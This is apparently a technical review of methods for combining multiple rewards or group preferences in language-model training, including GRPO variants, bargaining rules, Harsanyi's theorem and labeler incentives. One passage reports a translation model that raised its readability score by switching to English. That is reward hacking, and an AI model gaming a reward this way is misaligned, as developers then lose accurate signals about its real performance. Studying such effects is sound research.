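With more than two groups, the rule can also be inefficient. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, describe a three-person case in which it gives everyone a utility of 1/2, although another outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. The leximin version avoids this but satisfies only a weaker form of monotonicity, because no rule for three or more groups can satisfy the original form along with efficiency and symmetry.

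### Standardizing each reward before adding

GRPO adds the rewards for each sampled response and then standardizes the totals, which leaves the balance between the rewards as it was. Two methods reverse the order: MO-GRPO, from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, and GDPO, from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. For K rewards, the advantage of response j is

A_j = Σ_k (r_k,j − mean_k) / sd_k,

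where mean_k and sd_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward k over the responses sampled for the same prompt. GDPO then standardizes these totals again over the whole batch of prompts, so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards.

Subtracting the mean removes each reward's arbitrary zero, even if that zero varies by prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit. This method therefore needs no baseline, unlike the product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If X, Y and Z are the responses to one prompt, their advantages are −0.07, 0.16 and −0.09, and multiplying B's scores by 10 does not change these values. Each reward's implicit weight is 1/sd_k, which gives λ = 1.59 in the original units, within the range where a weighted sum picks Y.

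Ichihara and colleagues measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, adding them and then standardizing the sum gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward before adding gives 0.71 for both, or 1/√K for each of K uncorrelated rewards.

Their main experiment trained small language models to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised a Llama model's Japanese readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred each trained model's translation to the original model's.

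| Task and model | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0 | 76.8 |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0 | 88.8 |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6 | 68.8 |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9 | 68.1 |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2 | 71.7 |

Two other tests suggest that most of the benefit came from avoiding a badly chosen scale. In one, Ichihara and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, on older data, and kept them fixed during training. This also prevented the model from exploiting the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. In the other, they made the readability reward heavily penalize text that was not in Chinese. The Llama model trained with GRPO then won 71.5% of comparisons, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

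Standardizing rewards can also leave a model's scores almost unchanged. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. A Qwen model trained with MO-GRPO went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the reward model and from 0.42 to 0.44 on length. They consider this the right outcome for two conflicting objectives of equal importance. Someone who cared more about quality than length would prefer the GRPO model, which scored 5.81 on the reward model and 0.36 on length.

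Liu, Dong and colleagues standardize each reward separately for a different reason, which is that standardizing the total, as GRPO does, can hide differences between responses' scores. Suppose two responses are each checked for two properties, with 1 point per property, and one response scores 0. GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it scores 1 or 2. GDPO standardizes each reward before adding them, so the advantage is twice as large when the response scores 2. However, the standardized rewards can cancel when added. In one of their examples, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They state that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here, but the two standardized rewards are opposites and add up to zero.

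They tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. In tool calling, correctness scores ran from −3 to 3 and format scores were 0 or 1. GDPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. In mathematics, one reward gave 1 for a correct answer and the other gave 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, with one tie, and never exceeded the length limit more often than GRPO. Both mathematics rewards had the same range, so the improvement there did not come from correcting mismatched units.

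In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) separately tested rewards on different scales. They trained models without correct answers, using two rewards instead. The first was agreement among sampled answers, which lies between 0 and 1, and the second was the model's confidence in its own text, whose scale depends on vocabulary size. When they added the rewards before standardizing, confidence influenced the updates about ten times as much as agreement, and accuracy fell. GDPO, which standardizes each reward before adding them, prevented this.

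### When the spread sets the weights

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (Alibaba, 2026), which describes a system that plans tasks on mobile phones, argues that standardizing each reward separately changes the weights a developer intended and can change which responses rank higher. In an example with invented numbers, a successful response gets 1 point and a wasteful response loses 0.1. The model samples a wasteful success, two efficient successes and an efficient failure.

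| Combination | Wasteful success | Each efficient success | Efficient failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original total | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Success and waste standardized separately | −1.15 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

Standardizing cancels the 0.1 weight, so the wasteful success ties with the failure. GDPO lets the developer multiply the standardized reward by 0.1, which restores the order in this case. But the effective weight is then 0.1 divided by the standard deviation, which changes from prompt to prompt.

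This could make weights hard to use. Suppose a model samples 16 responses to a mathematics problem. Half are correct, and only one exceeds the length limit. Because violations are rare, the long response gets −3.9 from the standardized length reward, while a correct answer gets +1. If the long response is correct, its total is still negative when the developer halves the weight on length to 0.5, and becomes slightly positive only at a weight of about 0.25.

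Liu, Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often their 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. The arithmetic above cannot fully explain it, because GRPO responded just as little at 0.75 and 0.5. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

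The change in weights is a flaw only if the original scales meant something. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe trajectories, warns that dividing by the spread can distort training when the reward scales express priorities. The warning concerns GRPO's division of the total, but dividing each reward separately also changes the balance between them. By contrast, *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, counts it as a benefit that two responses with equal weighted sums can get different advantages. Giving them different advantages is an error if a developer chose the weights so that the two responses would count as equally good, but not if the weights were arbitrary.

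*Qwen-Planner-Agent* instead keeps the original sum and limits how much standardization can enlarge it. When the share of successful responses to a prompt reaches a threshold p, the divisor is at least √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 for p = 0.8. Small differences in efficiency among successful responses then produce small updates, in proportion to their weight. This method is not scale-invariant because it depends on the weights the developer chooses for the sum.

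Dividing by a small spread also enlarges errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's estimated gradient for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. GDPO applies the same division to each reward, so a reward that barely distinguishes the responses can contribute mostly noise, on the same scale as the other rewards. As a model becomes consistent on one reward during training, the spread of that reward shrinks and the few remaining deviations count for more.

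Adding uncorrelated rewards also weakens each one's correlation with the advantage. By the 1/√K formula, correctness has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage when there are two such rewards, but only 0.45 when there are five. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, reports that GDPO with five rewards failed and attributes the failure to this weakening. Three modified versions failed too, but one was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these runs are weak evidence about standardization. The book recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct responses, as Liu, Dong and colleagues did with length.

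### Ranks and quantiles

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids units by using only each group's ranking of the policies. A policy's quantile for a group is the share of all possible policies that the group likes less, so a policy the group prefers to 80% of them has a quantile of 0.8. The quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest quantile across the groups is highest. Applying any increasing function to a group's average scores does not change the result, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is unaffected only by changes of unit and zero point.

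Policies can mix actions in any proportion, so there are infinitely many. Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a convex shape, and the share of policies that a group likes less than a given one is measured as a fraction of the shape's volume. To find the best policy, their algorithm tries a quantile, calculates the score each group needs to reach it, and checks whether one policy can meet all those scores. It raises the quantile if one can and lowers it if none can.

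They prove that the policy at the shape's centre of mass reaches a quantile of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every group, however many groups there are. Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policies that a group likes less than the central one make up one side of such a cut, so they fill at least 1/e of the volume.

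A policy can meet this guarantee and still give every group very little. Suppose a hundred groups each want a different one of a hundred responses and get nothing from the others. If a policy gives every response 1% of the time, each group ranks it above about 63% of the alternatives, well over the guaranteed 37%, because most other policies give that group even less. But each group gets only 1% of its best possible gain.

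Alamdari and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated problem in which an inspector can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. An unmonitored warehouse can become risky and then have an incident. Each agent loses reward when certain warehouses have incidents. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents, so the agents' reward scales differed for reasons unrelated to their preferences.

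The next table gives averages over ten random versions of the problem. To compare outcomes, the researchers rescaled each agent's average reward so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all agents do equally well.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Geometric mean, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Geometric mean, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
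| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Max-min | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Sum of quantiles | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile rule | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

When there were five agents, each cared about a different warehouse, so they differed only by chance and in reward scale. The sum nearly ignored one agent, while the quantile rule treated all five almost equally. With ten agents, each caring about a random set of warehouses, the quantile rule again treated them most equally, but adding the quantiles gave a higher geometric mean.

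These results show that rules using raw scores can treat people very unequally when the scales are arbitrary. The researchers did not test the Nash product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or a standardized sum, so the results don't establish whether quantiles are better than other ways of removing the scale. A product with each agent's worst score as the baseline would by definition have had the highest geometric mean.

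The calculation is hard to extend to language models. The warehouse problem had 243 states and six actions, and the researchers sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate the quantiles. Almost every random policy for a language model writes gibberish, so any sensible policy would rank near the top for every group, and the quantiles would hardly distinguish between sensible policies. A developer could instead rank each response against samples from the reference policy, but the result would depend on what the reference policy tends to write.

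Ranks also don't measure how much better one response is than another. Two responses next to each other in a group's ranking can be almost equally good or very far apart, but their quantiles differ by the same small amount in both cases.

### An option that changes the choice without being chosen

All these rules pick Y from X, Y and Z, except the quantile rule, which cannot be applied because the example does not supply the measure over all possible policies that it needs. Suppose the developer discovers a fourth policy, W, which gives A a gain of 0 and B a gain of 30. The next table lists each rule's values for the policies in order, and then the policy it picks. "Sum of fractions" divides each group's gain by that group's best gain and adds the results.

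| Rule | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z, W |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of fractions | 1.17, 1.27, 1.20: Y | 1.03, 0.73, 0.40, 1.00: X |
| Standardized sum | −0.07, 0.16, −0.09: Y | 0.63, −0.15, −1.02, 0.54: X |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.17, 0.60, 0.20: Y | 0.03, 0.13, 0.20, 0: Z |
| Nash product | 10, 24, 12: Y | 10, 24, 12, 0: Y |

None of the rules picks W, but adding it changes the choice under three of them. W raises B's best gain from 6 to 30 and the standard deviation of B's gains from about 2.1 to 11.5, so each point of gain for B counts for less after rescaling. In a sum, this reduces the influence of B's preferences, with λ falling from about 1.6 to 0.33, and the choice moves to A's favourite. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's gain is now far below its best, so the choice moves towards B. The product rule keeps its choice because it has no unit to update and W's own product is 0.

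X beats W by small margins, and the two tie if the developer measures each group's range from its lowest gain instead of from the baseline. If the rule instead compares each group's lowest rank within the list, as a variant by Binois and colleagues does, adding W still changes the result, from a clear win for Y to a tie between Y and Z.

Allowing mixtures changes the comparison because W becomes useful. Using X and W about half the time each gives A a gain of about 5 and B about 15, and both the product rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule choose roughly this mixture. The two rules still differ when the new option cannot improve the product even as part of a mixture. For example, if the new policy gives A nothing and B a gain of 8, the product rule still chooses Y, with gains of 6 for A and 4 for B, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky gains move from 6.3 and 3.8 to 5.5 and 4.4.

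Someone who accepts individual monotonicity can defend that move by arguing that B gives up more by compromising and so has a stronger claim. The same argument counts against the standardized sum and the sum of fractions. When W appears, both rules cut B's gain from 4 to 1 because B had a better option that they did not choose.

In GDPO and MO-GRPO, the options are the responses the model samples for a prompt. If one batch contains X, Y and Z and the next also contains W, the first update favours Y and the second favours X, although neither group's preferences have changed. Larger samples make these reversals rarer, but the weights still depend on what the current policy tends to write.

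## The case for choosing weights openly

The product weights the groups indirectly through a baseline, the max-min rule through whichever group scores lowest, and the standardized sum through the spread of the scores. A developer could instead choose the weights directly and publish them. Ordinary RLHF doesn't avoid the choice of weights either, because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, it weights people by who is selected to label the data.

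### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

The main theoretical argument for a weighted sum is Harsanyi's theorem. It concerns lotteries over outcomes, which suits language models because a policy is already a lottery over responses. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives three premises for a fixed population:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
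- The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better all things considered, obeys the same axioms.
- If every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also strictly prefers it, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

These premises imply that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a sum of people's expected utilities, each multiplied by a positive weight. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good, so the overall value depends only on those utilities. By the second premise, the overall value of a 50–50 mixture is halfway between the values of its parts, and likewise for other proportions. A function with this property must be a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

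The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying a person's utilities by 10 does not change the preferences they represent, and dividing that person's weight by 10 then keeps the overall ranking the same. In the three-policy example, the top-ranked policy is X when λ is 1, Y when λ is 1.5 and Z when λ is 3, and all three choices satisfy the premises. Even when the units are fixed, the weights are sometimes not unique. If two groups have identical utilities, for example, only the sum of their weights affects the ranking.

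Equal treatment is a good reason for equal weights only if a point of utility means the same for each person. In a version of the theorem in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008), the weights are equal if swapping people's names never changes how good a list of utilities is. This condition treats gains of 10 for A and 1 for B as equivalent to gains of 1 for A and 10 for B, even if a point means more for one of them.

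The axioms already allow for such a comparison. d'Aspremont and Mongin prove that, for rankings of lists of utilities, the main axiom of expected utility theory is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same when utilities are shifted separately and rescaled by a common factor. The axiom doesn't require the ranking to stay the same when utilities are rescaled separately. With fixed weights, that would happen only if one group had all the weight. A developer who wants a weighted sum to be scale-invariant must therefore calculate the weights from the scores, as standardization does, and the weights can then change when the available options change.

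Harsanyi's theorem, like Nash's, uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that this utility need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory supplied one, but accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum of individual utilities.

A Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently a group chooses one definite response over another, which doesn't guarantee that the group would rank lotteries by their average score. This weakens the case for applying Harsanyi's theorem to reward models, but it doesn't favor the policy-level product or the max-min rule, which also start from average scores.

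### Why the other rules prefer mixtures

Independence is the axiom that conflicts with the other rules. It requires that if one lottery is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. A mixture of two equally good lotteries must therefore be exactly as good as either.

The policy-level product and the max-min rule both violate this. In the earlier example, where responses P and Q each benefit only one group, both rules assign 0 to each response alone but a positive value to an equal mixture. Many people would call that fair, because the mixture gives each group a chance. Greaves lists Sen and the economist Peter Diamond among those who question whether the expected-utility axioms should govern overall betterness.

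In the same case, the response-level product obeys the expected-utility axioms because it averages a value assigned to each response. But it violates the Pareto condition, since it prefers response R to the mixture of P and Q even though both groups expect more from the mixture. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum must violate one of its premises, and a developer who uses the product decides which one by choosing where to multiply.

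Giving up independence has practical consequences. Suppose one team has already fixed a model's behaviour on 80% of prompts, where it acts like policy Z, and a second team must choose between policies X and Y for the other 20%.

| Behaviour | A's average gain | B's average gain | Product | Lowest gain | Weighted sum, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X everywhere | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Y everywhere | 6 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
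| Z on 80%, X on 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 18 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| Z on 80%, Y on 20% | 2.8 | 5.6 | 15.7 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

All three rules rank Y above X when the model uses one policy everywhere. Once Z covers most prompts, the product and max-min rules rank X higher, because B already does well on those prompts and the rules now favor A on the rest. The weighted sum still ranks Y higher. The second team can therefore apply the weighted sum without knowing what the first team did, whereas under the other two rules it would have to reconsider whenever the first team changed anything.

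Whether this counts for or against the weighted sum depends on whether gains on one prompt should compensate for losses on another. For a single chatbot that serves the same groups every day, taking turns seems reasonable and the need for coordination seems acceptable.

### Adding a floor to a weighted sum

A weighted sum can leave a group with almost nothing, but a developer can prevent this and still use a weighted sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize a weighted sum subject to a minimum for each person. They prove that the result also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum and keeps everyone else's weight the same.

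In the example, equal weights pick X and leave B with a gain of 1. If the developer requires a gain of at least 3 for B and allows mixtures, the best choice uses X one-third of the time and Y two-thirds. A then gains 7.33 and B exactly 3. This in effect raises B's weight from 1 to 4/3, the value of λ at which X and Y tie. Setting every group's minimum at the highest level all groups can reach together gives a max-min policy.

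Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effects for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Without floors, the weighted sum left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

Floors do not solve the problem of units. If B's scores grow tenfold and the weights stay equal, Z has the highest sum, and B's score there is far above any floor it could have reached before. A floor protects a group that gets little weight, but another group's large numbers can still dominate the rest of the decision.

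### When larger scores mean larger stakes

Suppose B's scores are ten times as large because B has ten times as much to gain or lose. B might represent patients who act on a model's medical advice, and A readers who care about its tone. There is then good reason for the weighted sum to switch from X to Z, but the product stays at Y because it is designed to ignore differences in scale.

The defence depends on evidence that the scores measure stakes. The spread of Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently people choose, so a developer would need a second measure that means the same thing for both groups. It could, for example, ask members of each group how much of their own time they would give up to get the better of two responses. If B's answers were about ten times A's on pairs where B's score gaps were also ten times as large, the scores would be measuring something like stakes. If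 the answers were similar, the gaps would more likely reflect consistency. Time is an imperfect measure too, because an hour matters more to some people than to others.

A second check would be to give both groups questions with known answers, as in the experiment with tilted bars. If B's members were also more consistent on those questions, at least part of the spread in their scores would come from care or skill rather than from what they stood to gain.

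Research has not settled how to interpret differences in how consistently people choose. In the pooled reward models that Aouad and colleagues analyse, a person's weight approaches zero as their choices become certain. The researchers describe the people affected as those who care most or have the most informed opinions. Someone who cares more may deserve more weight in a sum of benefits, but an expert does not benefit more from a response merely by judging it more reliably.

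Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits scores so that the response people chose gets the higher score in as many comparisons as possible, without trying to match how often people choose each response. They tested it on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini simulated each person using a real person's survey answers and gave probabilities of preferring one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. The standard pooled fit disagreed with the average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%.

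The correct answer in this test was an average of preferences inferred from the model's stated probabilities, so the test could not show whether strong probabilities meant high stakes. The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences are distributed symmetrically around the average, so it does not cover the earlier case of a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority, where the sign estimator would make the same mistake as the pooled model.

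The choice of weights matters less when people want roughly the same thing, because most weights then lead to similar policies. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people's fitted preferences differed mainly in size for decisions about kidney allocation and food donations, but in direction for chatbot responses and trolley problems. The weights therefore appear to matter for language models.

A developer with good evidence about stakes can use it directly to set λ, whereas the product has no natural place for it. Raising B's exponent gives B more influence, but an exponent sets the rate at which percentage gains trade off, and nothing in the rule determines which exponent corresponds to stakes ten times as high. Without good evidence about stakes, the argument from stakes does not support a sum of raw scores, and ignoring the units is a sensible precaution.

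### Counting the groups

Multiplying the gains removes the need to choose units, but the result still depends on how many times each group appears. Entering A three times is the same as giving it an exponent of 3, which changes the choice from Y to X, with a product of 1,000 for X and 864 for Y. A developer could do this by accident by including separate reward models for accuracy, factuality and truthfulness, which are nearly the same objective.

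Giving each copy an exponent of 1/3 restores the original choice, but only if someone notices the copies and decides they should count once. Partial overlap is harder to correct. A combined exponent between 1 and 2 might be appropriate for two reward models that agree on most prompts, but when the models represent objectives rather than people, the exact number can't be found by counting people.

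A weighted sum has the same weakness, since entering A three times triples its weight. But its user already has to set a weight for every reward model, and can ask at that point whether two models measure the same thing. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given for both the sum and the product.

Adding an exact copy of a group doesn't change the max-min choice, but dividing a group in other ways can. Suppose group B has two equal halves. Under Y, one half gains 7.5 and the other 0.5, so B's average gain is still 4. Each half gains 1 under X and 6 under Z. The next table treats the halves as separate groups, each with half of B's original weight or exponent.

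| Rule | B as one group | B as two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1.5 | 11.5, 12, 11: Y | 11.5, 12, 11: Y |
| Product | 10, 24, 12: Y | 10, 11.6, 12: Z |
| Max-min | 1, 4, 2: Y | 1, 0.5, 2: Z |

The weighted sum gives the same result because the average of the two halves' scores equals the average for the whole group. This requires the two halves' scores to share a unit, which separately fitted reward models would not guarantee. The other rules give a different result because the finer division reveals people who gain very little under Y. Someone who cares about those people will consider the change an improvement, but it means that when developers choose the groups, they also choose whom to protect.

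The choice of groups often rests on a statistical procedure. Aouad and colleagues tried the clustering method from MaxMin-RLHF with two, three and five groups. With two groups, it predicted the average preference better than a single pooled model did, but the results got worse with three and five. Predictive accuracy can help choose the number of groups, but it does not show which groups deserve separate protection.

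### Who gains by misreporting

People who know their choices will shape a model may try to influence it. The next table shows which policy each rule picks when group B reports its preferences honestly and when it misreports them. B's true order is Z, then Y, then X.

| B's report | Sum | Max-min | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | X | Y | Y |
| All scores × 10 | Z | X | Y |
| All scores ÷ 10 | X | Z | Y |
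| Score for Y lowered from 4 to 1 | X | Z | Z |
| Baseline raised from 0 to 3.5 | X | Z | Z |

As in Moulin's radio example, B gains by exaggerating its scale under the sum and by understating it under the max-min rule, while neither changes the product rule's choice. This is an advantage over a sum of raw scores, but B can still influence the product rule by misstating how its scores compare with one another or with the baseline. If the baseline is the reference policy's average score, B cannot misstate it without also misstating its scores.

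Labelers normally report choices rather than numbers, but they can still affect a reward model's scale. Choosing the same way every time in close cases makes the fitted reward gaps larger, while giving some random answers makes them smaller.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the welfare sum used by Zhong and colleagues is safe from such manipulation. The paper's examples describe each response by two features. Response a has a value of ½ for both features, and response b has ¾ for the first and 0 for the second. A labeler's score for a response is a weighted sum of its feature values.

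In the example for the sum, labeler 1 values only the first feature and labeler 2 only the second. If both report honestly, a totals 1 and b totals ¾, so the sum picks a, which is worth ½ to labeler 1. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the total for a falls to ½, and the sum picks b, worth ¾ to labeler 1. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF when labeler 2 values both features at ½.

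Kleine Buening and colleagues do not examine the product, but their second example shows that it is vulnerable to misreporting too. With baselines of 0 and honest reports, the product is 0.25 for a and about 0.28 for b, so b wins. Labeler 2 prefers a, which is worth ½ to them, while b is worth ⅜. By pretending to care only about the second feature, labeler 2 reduces the product for b to 0 and gets a.

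A single labeler can also badly distort the sum. In another of their examples, every labeler except one likes response a, and the exception gets a tiny benefit from b. If that labeler claims to care intensely about a feature of b that matters to nobody, the sum switches to b and almost all the available welfare is lost.

The lie here changes only the scale of the labeler's scores, because it leaves the score for a at 0 and multiplies the score for b. With baselines of 0 and mixtures allowed, it would therefore not affect the product's result. With k labelers, the product would give a in k − 1 of every k responses whether or not that labeler lied. Limiting every labeler's preferences to the same overall size would also protect the sum when there are at least three labelers, because the others could then outweigh that labeler.

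### What protection from lying costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that makes honesty the best strategy in every situation achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, where k is the number of labelers. Their proof uses a case in which each labeler has a different favourite worth 1 point and everyone shares a second choice worth almost 1. The shared choice is worth almost k points in total. But by a classic theorem about voting, when there are three or more options, a rule under which no voter can gain by lying must either follow a single voter, possibly drawn at random, or restrict itself to two fixed options. Following one labeler means choosing that labeler's favourite, which yields only about 1 point in total.

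This theorem does not apply to the voting schemes of Wojtowicz and colleagues, which ignore how strongly people prefer a response, because each prompt in their model has only two possible responses. They show that one such scheme, which follows the preference of a randomly chosen person, can lose almost all the welfare that a weighted sum would achieve when a few people care strongly and most people weakly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in the four datasets they examined, where this pattern did not generally arise.

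Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each labeler values each feature, then taking the median across labelers instead of the average. They train the policy on these medians, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. If training can adjust every feature independently, the policy raises features with a positive median and lowers those with a negative one. A labeler who wants more of a feature cannot turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, because that labeler's value for the feature is already positive.

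Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The paper also states that the policy approaches the best total welfare as the number of labelers and the data from each increase. That result needs a further condition, because the median and the average need not converge to the same value. If 70% of labelers value a feature at 1 and 30% at −10, the median stays at 1 and the average at −2.3 however many labelers there are. The median thus fails, like the sign estimator, when a minority has much more at stake.

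Payments could in principle discourage lying while preserving information about the strength of preferences, and *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* proposes such a scheme. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

A developer who prefers a weighted sum can remove the simplest incentive to misreport by dividing each group's scores by their range and then applying published weights. Multiplying all of B's scores by 10 then has no effect, as under the product. With equal weights, the sum picks Y when B is honest. If B lowers its score for Y from 4 to 1, X and Z tie, so B risks getting its least favourite policy. The normalization provides the protection, but it would also remove any real difference in stakes unless the developer restored it through the weights.

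## What experiments comparing the rules have found

The arguments so far concern which policy each rule ranks highest. Training may not reach that policy, so only experiments can show how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Several teams have compared language models trained under different rules. How much we can learn about scale from each comparison depends on whether its rewards conflict and whether they already share a unit.

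### Nine methods on mathematics problems

The broadest comparison comes from Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They tested nine existing methods, each of which weights several rewards to produce one update. Five of these weight the scores:

- The plain sum gives every reward the same weight.
- A Lagrangian method raises the weight of any reward that is below a set target.
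- Smooth Tchebycheff, a soft relative of the max-min rule, gives more weight to rewards that are further below the best value seen so far.
- Dynamic and PAMA adjust the weights in other ways during training.

The other four, including Nash-MTL, weight the rewards' gradients. None of the nine multiplies the scores of a response.

The main test used mathematics problems and three separate rewards of 0 or 1, for a correct answer, for a clear step-by-step layout, and for being shorter than the average training response so far. Lu and Jiang count a reward as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another reward improves. In every case they found on these problems, the correct-answer reward suffered the interference.

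| Model | Methods with interference | Fall in accuracy from its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 8 of 9 | 10 to 42 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 9 of 9 | 10 to 16 points, except 4 for PAMA |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 1 of 9, the plain sum | 20 points |

The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of method. Results also varied among the larger models, which Lu and Jiang trained with only one or two of the methods. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B.

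Combining the rewards caused most of the damage. When Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5 base model on accuracy alone, it finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% for the plain sum, and its responses averaged 505 tokens instead of 113. The length reward may have made this worse because it judges responses against their average length, which falls as they get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them never ends.

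All three rewards run from 0 to 1, so mismatched ranges cannot explain these results. The experiment shows that conflicts between rewards can harm performance on one of them even when the ranges match.

### How one reward can fall while the total rises

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a formula for a small training step. If the step has size η and the combined score is s, it multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + η(s − s̄), where s̄ is the current average of s. The average of any single reward r then changes by about

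η · Cov(r, s),

where Cov is the covariance across the model's responses to a prompt. A reward rises if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that reward. For a plain sum, this covariance is the reward's own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards. If two rewards conflict, the second can outweigh the first one's variance and push it down.

Rescaling one reward model's scores can reverse which average rises. Suppose a model gives X, Y and Z equally often as responses to a prompt. A's scores then have a variance of 10.7 and B's have a variance of 4.2, with a covariance of −6.7. By the formula, a small step with a weight of λ on B changes A's average in proportion to 10.7 − 6.7λ and B's in proportion to 4.2λ − 6.7. The plain sum (λ = 1) therefore raises A's average and lowers B's. Multiplying B's scores by 10 (λ = 10) reverses both directions.

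Both averages rise only if λ is between 1.58 and 1.60. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives a λ of 1.59. This works because two standardized rewards each have a covariance of 1 + ρ with their sum, where ρ is the correlation between them, and 1 + ρ is never negative. A small exact step therefore lowers neither average when two rewards are standardized before adding, as in GDPO and MO-GRPO. With three rewards, one average can still fall, for example if that reward has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two.

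The evidence for the covariance explanation is mixed. The explanation fits the results on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, where the three rewards were for following the instructions, for length up to 150 words (a stand-in for helpfulness) and for conciseness. Under the plain sum, the length reward had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value while instruction-following gained 0.19. The explanation does not fit the results on the mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from about 50% to 36% even though it had a negative covariance with the total on fewer than 1% of prompts.

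Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the formula covering only one step. This can't be the whole explanation, because a series of small steps that each raise accuracy should also raise it overall. The formula also assumes that the responses to each prompt can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, an update for one prompt changes the responses to others, which may cause some of the loss. A second analysis by Lu and Jiang suggests that training can stall when the model rarely produces the best response, but it relies on quantities that take too much computation to calculate for a real language model. It therefore remains uncertain why the Qwen3 models resisted interference.

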